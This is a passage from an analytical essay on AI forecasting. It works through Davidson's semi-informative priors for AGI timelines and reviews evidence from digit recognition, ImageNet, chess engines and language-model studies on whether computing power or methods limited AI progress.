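The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. The networks that transformed computer vision work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also design each network and collect the examples it learns from. Brooks added that chips were no longer improving as quickly, so researchers could not count on ever cheaper computing. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher,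 emphasised data. A program can generate all the examples it needs to learn Go by playing itself millions of times, but a program that diagnoses a rare disease cannot generate its own examples, so built-in knowledge still helps.

Brooks was right about the design of networks, but this contradicts Sutton less than it first seems to. The fact that objects can move around a picture is a much smaller piece of knowledge to build into a network than a list of rules for recognising a cat, and the network can still improve with more compute. The computing costs Brooks warned about have not slowed AI much so far, because companies have spent more. Welling's objection has held up better in fields where data are scarce or expensive to collect, such as robotics.

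Many people regard language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, since developers improved them for years largely by training bigger models on more text. Sutton himself has doubts, and said in a 2025 interview that language models use enormous computing power but also depend on human knowledge, in the form of text that people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually.

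Sutton's essay also extrapolates from history, and it shares a weakness with the argument from repeated failure. He chose four fields in which search or learning eventually worked best. People remember the methods that improved with more computing power and forget those that didn't, so the pattern probably looks more regular than it was. Even the successful methods changed a great deal, so the history alone can't show how much of the improvement came from faster machines. To find out, someone would have to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones.

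## How much decades of failure should lower the odds

One way to measure how strongly AI's past failures suggest that AI is hard is to start with a guess about how likely each attempt was to succeed, then use probability theory to calculate how far the failures should lower that guess. The answer depends mostly on how easy one expected AGI to be before anyone tried, and for many reasonable starting points the reduction is small.

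### Laplace's rule

The simplest method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days doesn't work, because after three sunrises it would imply that a fourth is certain. The same calculation gives AGI a chance of zero, as it would for anything not yet invented.

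Laplace assumed that every trial succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Imagine settling each trial by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and counting a success if the number is below p. Since p could also be anywhere between 0 and 1, it is like one more random draw. If there are n trials, all of them fail only when p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second chance by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the chance that the next trial fails after n failures. It therefore succeeds with probability

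1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2).

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) began by applying this rule to AGI. He counted each year since 1956 as a trial, which gave 64 failures by 2020 and a 1/66 chance of success the following year. The chance of failure in all 16 years through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81, which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by then.

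Davidson thought this was far too high, because the rule gives the very first trial a 50 percent chance. Someone who used it at the Dartmouth workshop would have been 91 percent confident of AGI within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial. Monthly trials give a 99 percent chance over the same ten years, and two-year trials give 83 percent. Laplace's rule leaves out what people already knew in 1956, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

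### Starting from a lower guess

Davidson replaced the 50 percent with a first-trial probability, f, which is the chance one would have given the first trial before seeing any failure. He also used a number v to set how firmly a person holds that guess. He called v the number of "virtual successes", because the formula works as if the person had already seen v successes in v/f trials. After n real failures, they have seen v successes in v/f + n trials, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

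v / (v/f + n) = 1 / (1/f + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1.

Davidson gives the example of a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she expected rain on half of all days, and v is 1, her estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If she expected rain on one day in 50, it falls only to 1/60, because ten dry days are roughly what she expected.

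If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 71 failed years, counting both 1956 and 2026. (Davidson's way of counting would give 70.) The table applies the formula to several starting points, with v = 1.

| Chance given to the first year | Yearly chance after 71 failures | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/73 | 12% |
| 1/10 | 1/81 | 11% |
| 1/50 | 1/121 | 8% |
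| 1/100 | 1/171 | 6% |
| 1/300 | 1/371 | 3% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1071 | 1% |

Decades of failure should greatly lower the estimates of people who expected AI to be easy, but hardly change those of people who expected it to take centuries. Someone who gave even odds of success in the first year has to divide their estimate by more than 36, while someone who began at 1/300 has to lower it by only about a fifth.

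The formula can also be applied to real forecasts. When v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N means even odds of success within N − 1 trials. I. J. Good's guess in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years therefore implies a chance of roughly 1/21 a year. After 67 years of failure, that chance should have fallen to 1/88. The median answer in Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists was 50 years, or 1/51 a year, which should now be 1/105. Good was much more hopeful than the typical respondent, but the two estimates are now close, and both still leave roughly a one in ten chance of AGI in the next decade. Converting the forecasts this way is only approximate, since Good and the survey's respondents may have been more or less certain than the formula assumes.

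A sceptic can make the same failures lower the estimate more by choosing a smaller v. Suppose someone began with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then saw a century of failure. The estimate falls to 1/110 if v is 10, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/1100 if v is 0.1.

Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. If the yearly chance really is 1/100, fifty years of failure are more likely than not, so he thought they should not lower the estimate to 1/600, as they do when v is 0.1. A century of failure has only a 37 percent chance at that rate, which he thought surprising enough to lower the estimate below 1/110.

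A very small v suits someone who thought AGI would be either easy or extraordinarily hard, because a few decades of failure would then nearly rule out "easy". McCarthy's range of five to 500 years is fairly close to this view. With v at 0.1, a person who started at 1/300 would now be at about 1/1010 instead of 1/371. A sceptic who wants to draw a strong conclusion from the record therefore needs a reason to think AGI was unlikely from the start to be moderately hard.

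### Choosing the first-trial probability

The result depends more on f than on any other input, and f can't be measured directly. Davidson looked at how often people had succeeded at four kinds of project that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Yearly chance it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established scientific field tried to build | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | People remember the fields that succeeded |
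| Major technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | It is unclear what belongs on the list |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | At most a couple of past cases |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Proving a conjecture may be nothing like building AGI |

He considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant. His list had 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years. The projects under way in 2020 are a check on optimism. The world does not see several revolutions a decade, as it should if scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and each has a high chance of success every year.

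Davidson settled on a first-trial probability of 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. This gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving in the first hundred years of AI research. He called all the supporting arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise helpful explanation, mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is his chance of AGI by 2036 when each trial is a year. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would have meant even odds of AGI by about 1980.

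### Davidson's estimate for 2036

Davidson asked what someone who went into isolation in 1956 should have believed about AGI in 2021. Each year this person learned how much time, labour and computing AI research had used, and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what experts expected. He counted a system as AGI only if it cost no more than a person doing the same work.

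His central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100. These are averages over several versions of the model, and they include a small chance that AGI is impossible.

The bottom of the range comes mainly from setting the first-trial probability at 1/1000, a figure so low that 64 failures barely change it. Davidson concluded that the record of failure is a good reason to doubt very confident forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. But anyone who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5 percent must have a reason other than past failure, such as having expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

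The record is also weak evidence that AGI is impossible, unless one assumes that AGI would be easy if it were possible. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20 percent chance that AGI was impossible. If AGI is possible and f is 1/300, a run of 64 failures has an 82 percent chance, so seeing it should raise that belief to only 23 percent. If they assumed AGI would be easier and set f at 1/10, the same run has only a 12 percent chance, and the belief should rise to 67 percent.

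Davidson also calculated that if nobody built AGI by 2025, the estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent, partly because fewer years would remain. In this calculation the early 2020s are simply more years of failure, though language models improved greatly during them. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for people to adjust for evidence of this kind, so it is a mistake to quote it as his forecast of when AGI will arrive.

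### What counts as a trial

If each year is one trial, 1975 counts as much as 2025, although far more people now work on AI and use far more computing power. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done and, separately, as a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system.

| Definition of a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
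|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest amount of compute | 2% | 15% | 25% |

When he measured trials by research work instead of years, he chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, would get the same result as with yearly trials. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, so each year counted as more trials for AI than for a typical field.

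To include compute, he had to decide how many doublings of compute to treat as equivalent to one doubling of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given score on the ImageNet photographs by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research work roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

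Counting more trials per year raises the estimate, even though it adds past failures as well as future chances. Suppose each year contains three trials instead of one, and the chance of success per trial starts at 1/300 either way. There are then 192 failures by 2020 instead of 64, and 48 more trials by 2036 instead of 16. The chance of success by 2036 rises from 4.2 to 8.9 percent. The extra chances outweigh the extra failures because failures are weak evidence for someone who starts out this sceptical.

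The definition of a trial matters even more if Moravec was right that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. If a trial is a doubling of the compute available to a program, there were almost no trials in those thirty years and about nine between 1990 and 1998, when compute rose from 1 to 500 MIPS.

Extending the count to the present requires some rough assumptions. A 500-MIPS computer does about 1.3 × 10^15 operations in a month. Davidson reports that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. That is about 230 million times as much as the month of computing, or 28 doublings. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs have since grown at least a thousandfold, which adds ten more doublings.

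| Period | Years | Doublings of compute per program |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | 30 | About 0 |
| 1990–1998 | 8 | 9 |
| 1998–2020 | 22 | About 28 |
| 2020–2026 | 6 | At least 10 |

The figures mix Moravec's typical programs with the largest recent ones, which exaggerates the growth after 1998. The 28 would also become about 30 if a program in 1998 ran for a week instead of a month, or about 24 if it ran for a year. But the overall pattern would still be that nearly half of the failed years since 1960 came before 1990, while almost all of the failed doublings came after.

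This supports the computing-power argument, because the long stretch without AGI before 1990 becomes very weak evidence. But people who make that argument can no longer say that AI has hardly been tried, because by their own measure there have been about 47 trials, most of them recent. Someone who gave each doubling a 1/20 chance of producing AGI should now give the next one 1/67. Their chance of AGI within ten more doublings would be 13 percent, compared with 34 percent if they ignored the failures.

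Davidson counted more doublings than this because he started from the compute one dollar would buy in 1956. He estimated that the price of computing had since fallen by a factor of 100 billion and that training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. Together these give about 59 doublings by 2020. By his figures, though, a dollar in 1956 bought only about 650,000 operations, which a 1-MIPS machine could run in less than a second. It's hard to see the first few doublings from there as serious attempts at AGI.

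### When to start counting

People who think early AI never had a fair chance can also start the count later. Davidson tried 2000, because he thought computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around then. He also tried 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols, and 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. The table gives his results for AGI by 2036 with yearly trials.

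| Start of the count | f = 1/50 | f = 1/100 | f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

The figures for 5000 BC are misleading because they count a year in the Bronze Age as just as good a chance to build AGI as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 amounted to only 139 to 220 modern years. With f at 1/300, this weighting put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 3 percent.

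For someone who starts at 1/300, leaving out every failure before 2000 raises the chance only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. When using early AI's failures to estimate the odds, that person can largely ignore the dispute over whether it had enough computing power. The dispute matters much more to someone who thinks AGI should be fairly easy on good hardware. If they start at 1/50, leaving out the same failures raises the chance from 12 to 19 percent. Davidson's estimate reached 28 percent when he combined optimistic assumptions and a late start date with trials based on compute.

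### When the difficulty could be almost anything

Davidson's formula has no upper limit on how much effort AGI might take. Another approach starts by guessing one. In *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a lecture at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) considered problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. He set out this approach in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, with examples including economical fusion power and a superintelligent machine. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but someone could estimate its cost fairly well.

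For problems of unknown difficulty, he suggested spreading one's uncertainty evenly over orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the total effort then has the same chance of being the one that brings success. If the problem needs at least x units of effort and at most y, the chance of solving it by the time people have spent z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 1,000 to about a million researcher-years, a range of ten doublings, and is equally likely to be solved in each. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, the first doubling has a 1/10 chance of solving it. If that fails, the second has a 1/9 chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 1/8 chance.

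Here each failure makes the next doubling more likely to succeed, because it rules out part of the range below the ceiling. But each doubling also takes twice as much work as the last, so the chance of success per researcher-year still falls. The first doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years and has a 1/10 chance of success, or one in 10,000 per researcher-year. The second takes 2,000 and has a 1/9 chance, or one in 18,000 per researcher-year, and for the third the figure is one in 32,000.

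This model's results depend heavily on its ceiling. If nine of the ten doublings fail, the model makes the last certain to succeed, which nobody should believe about a real research problem. When a reader asked about problems that might be impossible, Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying the result by one's present estimate of the chance that the problem is solvable. That estimate should fall as failures accumulate. Someone who began 80 percent sure that the problem was solvable within the range should be only 29 percent sure after nine failed doublings, and should give the tenth that same chance of success.

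One possible ceiling on the compute needed for AGI is the amount of computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, since evolution produced general intelligence. Davidson used Ajeya Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. If the largest training runs now use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some 48 doublings remain, and the next has a 1/48 chance of producing AGI. Ten more doublings by 2036 would make the chance of AGI by then about 21 percent. Davidson's own version of this calculation gave 22 percent on average. Both figures depend on the assumptions that this much compute would be enough and that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any doubling below the ceiling.

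Someone who has no idea of the most effort AI could take can use a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of total effort has the same chance of success, however much effort has already failed. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used one in *Predicting AGI* to estimate when researchers will be able to see how much further they have to go. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *New Paper*, they compared this to predicting when an aeroplane will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off.

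One version of the Pareto distribution, closely related to Laplace's rule, gives a project a one-half chance of succeeding by the time its age doubles. A project that has failed for 71 years would then have even odds of succeeding in the next 71. Davidson warned against applying this reasoning to anything that has only just begun. A month-old building, for example, is unlikely to be demolished within another month, because most buildings last much longer. This reasoning becomes sound once a project has lasted far longer than anyone expected, as AI has by Good's standards. For someone who started with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, 71 years is still early, and the odds of success would be even only over the next 370 years.

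A comment under Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applied similar reasoning to people instead of years. If the number of people in a position to wonder about AGI grows exponentially, most of them live shortly before AGI arrives, and the typical one is only one doubling away from it. But someone could have made the same argument in 1970 or 1990, and the number of AI researchers has doubled several times since then.

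### Objections to counting trials

AI researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was much less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1997, yet Davidson's basic formula gives the earliest years the highest chance. To account for this, he modelled AGI as a set of separate tasks that researchers must all complete. The yearly chance then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent with one task to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because less of that chance fell in the early years.

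These figures assume that nobody knows how many tasks are left. A sceptic could instead assume that several independent problems, perhaps including continual learning and reliability, have each gone unsolved since 1956, and apply Laplace's rule to each. The chance of solving them all by 2036 is then 20 percent if one problem is left, 4 percent if two are left and 0.8 percent if three are left. This is probably the best way to get a forecast of slow progress from the formula, but it works only if the problems are independent. In this model, having solved 997 problems out of 1,000 doesn't raise the odds of solving the last three. In practice, a single advance often helps with many problems, as the training behind language models did.

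The idea of a first trial is also artificial. Nobody at Dartmouth wrote down the chance of AGI within a year. People who choose a figure now already know about the decades of failure and may pick a low one because of them. If they then lower it again to account for the failures, they count the same evidence twice. Davidson advised considering a longer period, such as the chance of success in the first twenty years. This at least stops the result from depending on whether a trial lasts a month or a year. He added that one can drop the trials and treat the formula as a guess about the total effort AGI will take. He argued that other reasonable guesses would change his results by less than a factor of two.

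Another complaint is that the method could give respectable odds to almost anything, including turning lead into gold. Davidson replied that alchemists started much earlier, that almost nobody works on the problem now, and that we should give far more weight to the possibility that it can't be done. AGI, by contrast, is the aim of a serious field, most experts think it feasible, and human brains show that general intelligence can exist. This is a fair answer, but it makes the result depend heavily on prior judgements about what is feasible, which is what optimists and sceptics disagree about. Davidson wanted to test the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. Without such a test, it's hard to say how accurate the estimates are.

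The academic reviewers whose comments were published with the report worried more about its precision than its conclusion. Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions up front, with papers that make readers dig for them.

Another reviewer called the report the most serious attempt to forecast AGI they had seen, but would not have bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer thought a single probability hides how little anyone knows. A sensible person might treat a coin they know is fair differently from a coin they know nothing about, even though they would give both a probability of one half of landing heads. The reviewer also expected the report to have missed important possibilities, such as a government opposing AI research or a country attacking a rival to stop it from building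 AGI first. They wanted Davidson to keep several probabilities, with a weight for each, instead of averaging them into one.

Davidson agreed that his results were only one perspective and said he had begun with the simplest version. He also gave an example in which the decision depends on how a person weighs competing views. Suppose five views are equally plausible and only one implies that AGI is near. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is worth only 3/5 on average, so a person who goes by the average does not invest. But investing when AGI is far away loses 1, while failing to invest when it is near loses 2, so a person who mainly wants to avoid the worst regret would invest.

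Counting trials also treats all failures as the same. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models a researcher who must divide limited effort among approaches of unknown quality. Each failure could mean the approach is bad or the problem is hard, so the best strategy is sometimes to return to an approach that has already failed. AI researchers did this with neural networks.

The failure of one approach to AI can raise the odds that another is right. Suppose that either hand-written rules or neural networks will lead to AGI, but not both, and that each is equally likely to be the right approach. Suppose also that if rules were right, several decades of work on them would have had a 50 percent chance of success. If that work fails, the chance that rules are right falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the chance that neural networks are right rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If both approaches might be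 wrong, the failure also makes AGI look harder, and the chance that neural networks are right rises less. A count of failed years cannot separate these effects, because it leaves out which methods failed and why.

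## Evidence on whether computing power was what was missing

Experiments can help show whether weak computers or inadequate methods held early AI back, which a count of failures cannot do. If the computers were the problem, old methods should work well on new machines, and new methods should be too slow to be useful on old ones. If a new method does well on an old machine, that counts against the computing-power argument, because researchers could have had the same success decades earlier if they had known how. People have tried both combinations in digit reading, image recognition and chess.

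### Old neural networks on graphics chips

In the 2000s, most researchers believed that plain neural networks with many layers did not train properly. The standard training procedure, back-propagation, works backwards from the network's errors to decide how much to change each connection. In a deep network the correction shrinks at every layer, so the earliest layers hardly learn. Researchers turned to more complicated designs, or trained the layers one at a time before training the whole network. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether the plain networks just needed more training time.

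"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) used ordinary back-propagation to train networks with up to 12 million connections on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A graphics card made for video games ran the training about 40 times faster than the computer's main processor. Training the best network took 114 hours, and would have taken about six months on the main processor. That network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, while the previous records, both from more complicated methods, were 39 and 40.

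A lead of four digits is too small to show that the plain network was better than its rivals, but the result does show that a method many people had given up on could match the best. The network could not have been trained much earlier, because training took more than 10^15 changes to individual connections. A 1-MIPS computer of the 1980s would have needed over 30 years, even if it could make each change in a single instruction.

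The result depended on more than speed. Before each pass through the training images, the program rotated, stretched and warped them to imitate natural variation in handwriting, so the network rarely received the same image twice. Cireşan and colleagues credited this with preventing such a large network from memorising its examples. They took the most important kind of warping from work published in 2003. The old learning procedure therefore needed extra examples as well as a fast chip, although only a fast chip could process so many.

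In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto applied the same approach to photographs with AlexNet. They entered it in an annual competition based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong 15.3 percent of the time, and the runner-up 26.2 percent. The 15.3 percent came from averaging several networks, but a single network was still wrong only about 18 percent of the time.

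AlexNet had 60 million connections and trained on 1.2 million photographs for five to six days, using two consumer graphics cards. Its basic design came from the 1980s. The newer parts included a simpler artificial neuron that sped up training, and "dropout", which switches off neurons at random so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Its designers said that the network's size was limited by the memory on their cards and by how long they were willing to train it, and that they expected better results simply from faster chips and more data.

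AlexNet combined faster chips, newer methods and far more data, so we can't tell from its victory which of them mattered most. But training it on an older computer would have been impractical. Outside estimates put its training at about 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken about 30 years on one of the 500-MIPS computers that Moravec described in 1998.

### A 1989 network re-run in 2022

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy separated the effects of speed, methods and data more carefully. In 2022 he rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun's team had described in 1989, which read handwritten digits from American postcodes and was one of the first to learn a practical task by back-propagation. The original had fewer than 10,000 connections, trained on 7,291 small images for three days on a workstation, and misread 5 percent of the test digits.

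Karpathy's laptop did the same training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. The original images were probably lost, so he used shrunken MNIST digits instead, and his copy misread 4.09 percent of them. The faster computer had therefore shortened the training but changed little else. Training the original design for longer did not help much either. He then added newer methods one after another, and finally more data.

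| Change, added to those above it | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1989 design | 4.09% |
| Newer way of scoring errors during training | 4.38% |
| Newer rule for adjusting connections | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| Dropout and simpler neurons | 1.59% |
| 50,000 training images instead of 7,291 | 1.25% |

The newer methods removed about 60 percent of the mistakes without any additional images. In 1989 they would have lengthened training from three days to about twelve, which would have been feasible for LeCun's team. This is the clearest case where the computers of the time were powerful enough for a better result and researchers missed it because they lacked the ideas.

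More data helped even without the newer methods, reducing the error from 4.09 to 2.74 percent. But Karpathy's network went through the larger collection 100 times, so it processed about 30 times as many images as the original network. This would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation, so some of the gain from more data arguably depended on faster computers.

Faster computers also help people find better methods sooner. At three days a run, a researcher with one workstation could train the 1989 network about 120 times in a year, while Karpathy's laptop could train it about 350,000 times. Karpathy knew which methods to try because others had spent decades running experiments, many of them on faster machines than LeCun's team had.

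### Old and new chess programs

Chess makes the comparison easier because old programs can still play against new ones. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two tests. The first, on an old machine, measures how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old one. The second, on a new machine, measures how much extra computing power the old program needs to beat the new one. If the new program's advantage is much larger on the new machine, part of the improvement in software was adaptation to faster hardware.

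*Measuring hardware overhang*, by the pseudonymous blogger hippke, estimated that the modern chess program Stockfish would play at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997, but with better software, a home computer could have matched him three years earlier. However, chess programs that use neural networks lose more strength on slow machines, so the newest kind of program would have been the least useful in 1994.

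*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the opposite test, in which hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, on modern hardware. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 percent. Rebel's rating was 2,415 on a 1994 PC and rose to around 2,689 with about 200 times more computing power. Stockfish 13's was 3,630 on a modern PC. Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish on equal hardware, drew 18 and won none.

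By this calculation, hardware explains only 274 of the 1,215 points between them, or 23 percent. But the share depends on which change comes first. If the 1994 PC had run a modern program, hippke estimates that it would have played at about Kasparov's level, roughly 2,850 points. Faster hardware would then have supplied the remaining 780 points, or 64 percent. This share is rough because it mixes two versions of Stockfish and several rating lists. Still, the order matters because a good program gains much more from a faster computer than a poor program does.

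A comparison over a shorter period split the credit more evenly between hardware and software. Between 2013 and 2021, a good home computer became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version, and an eightfold increase closed 30 to 50 percent of the rating gap, depending on the rating list. In a reverse test, the 2021 version matched the 2013 version with about a twenty-seventh of the computing power. Because the advantage was similar in both tests, Stockfish's improvement was probably not just adaptation to faster machines, though the reverse test used only ten games.

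Logic programs show a similar balance between gains from software and gains from hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on solvers for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers. Chess and logic were central to symbolic AI, so its slow progress had at least two causes, slow computers and programs that used them much less well than they could have.

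### How much of the progress in language models came from algorithms

Nobody can run today's largest language models on 1990 computers, so researchers measure the contribution of better methods indirectly, by how much less compute a newer method needs to get the same result as an older one. A method that needs half as much compute has a twofold gain.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that methods for training language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without individual improvements from that period. Most of the changes less than doubled efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a 21.7-fold total, but when they combined the changes they measured only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding other people's estimates for improvements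 they had not tested, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold.

Varying the size of the training run revealed most of the missing gain. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a passage one word at a time while keeping a memory of earlier words. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, compare the words in a passage directly with one another. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gave the first Transformers about a 350-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and the other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,400-fold.

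On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the reconstructed gain came from the Transformer and the better rule, both of which help much more in large training runs. The Transformer reached the easier target with about 10^15 operations, roughly what a 500-MIPS computer could do in a month. If someone had invented the Transformer in 1998 and tried it on such a machine, it would have looked like a modest improvement. Similarly, when Karpathy shrank a Transformer for images to the size of the 1989 network, it did worse than the old design.

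The figure of 3,400 is an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues used Transformers with at most 29 million connections, and had to extend the trend for LSTMs by a factor of about 100,000. They also admit that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' results. Their evidence that the gap widens is much stronger than their evidence for how wide it eventually becomes.

Another recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined the results of 38 tests into a single score for each of 179 models. They assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F according to

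C = k log F + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, which gave about 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

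The range around this estimate runs from 1, which would mean no progress in methods, to 50. It is wide because k came from only three families of four models each, and a small change in k changes the answer a lot. The equation also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

The estimate of 22,000 comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models. They found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The compute developers used grew faster over the same period, doubling about every six months. From 2014 to 2023, larger training runs contributed about 20 doublings and better methods about 14. In a separate calculation, scale accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and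 methods for 5 to 40 percent.

More recent figures give methods a larger role. In Epoch AI's 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, guessed that better methods and data now reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten a year, though he would not have been surprised by anything from two to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest models grows by a factor of about five a year. These estimates make it likely that methods and compute both contributed a great deal, but they are too uncertain to show which contributed more.

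### Why the two are hard to separate

Better data would not solve this problem, because the gains from compute and methods are not independent. When an improvement helps large training runs more than small ones, its measured value rises as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which ever-larger models of one modern type seem to become 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs. The same models show no yearly progress relative to ordinary Transformers, only a constant twofold gain.

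Some inventions also matter mainly because they let people use more compute. Larger networks tend to become unstable during training or run out of memory, and much research goes into preventing these problems. Patel and Han argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) that preventing them was probably the main contribution of recent work on model design. Tests on small models miss most of that value, because small models rarely have these problems.

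Cheap compute also lets researchers find methods by trial and error. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Other ideas look good only at large scale. Training models to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with the small models of 2019, but it became important once models were larger. A laboratory without enough compute could therefore have tested the right idea and reasonably dropped it.

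A historian can therefore blame the same missing method on a lack of ideas or a lack of compute. This gives some support to Moravec's argument that slow computers led to a shortage of ideas. But slow computers can't explain why nobody found a method that took little compute to test and helped small networks too, such as shifting Karpathy's digits by one pixel.

### Missing data, missing ideas and unsuitable hardware

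A lack of data is the strongest rival explanation. AlexNet would not have been possible without ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009. They collected millions of pictures from the internet and paid online workers to label them. Nobody could have done this cheaply in 1989, since there was no web to search and no large online workforce. *The Oral History of AI*, the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's account of an interview with LeCun, describes data as expensive and slow to collect early in his career.

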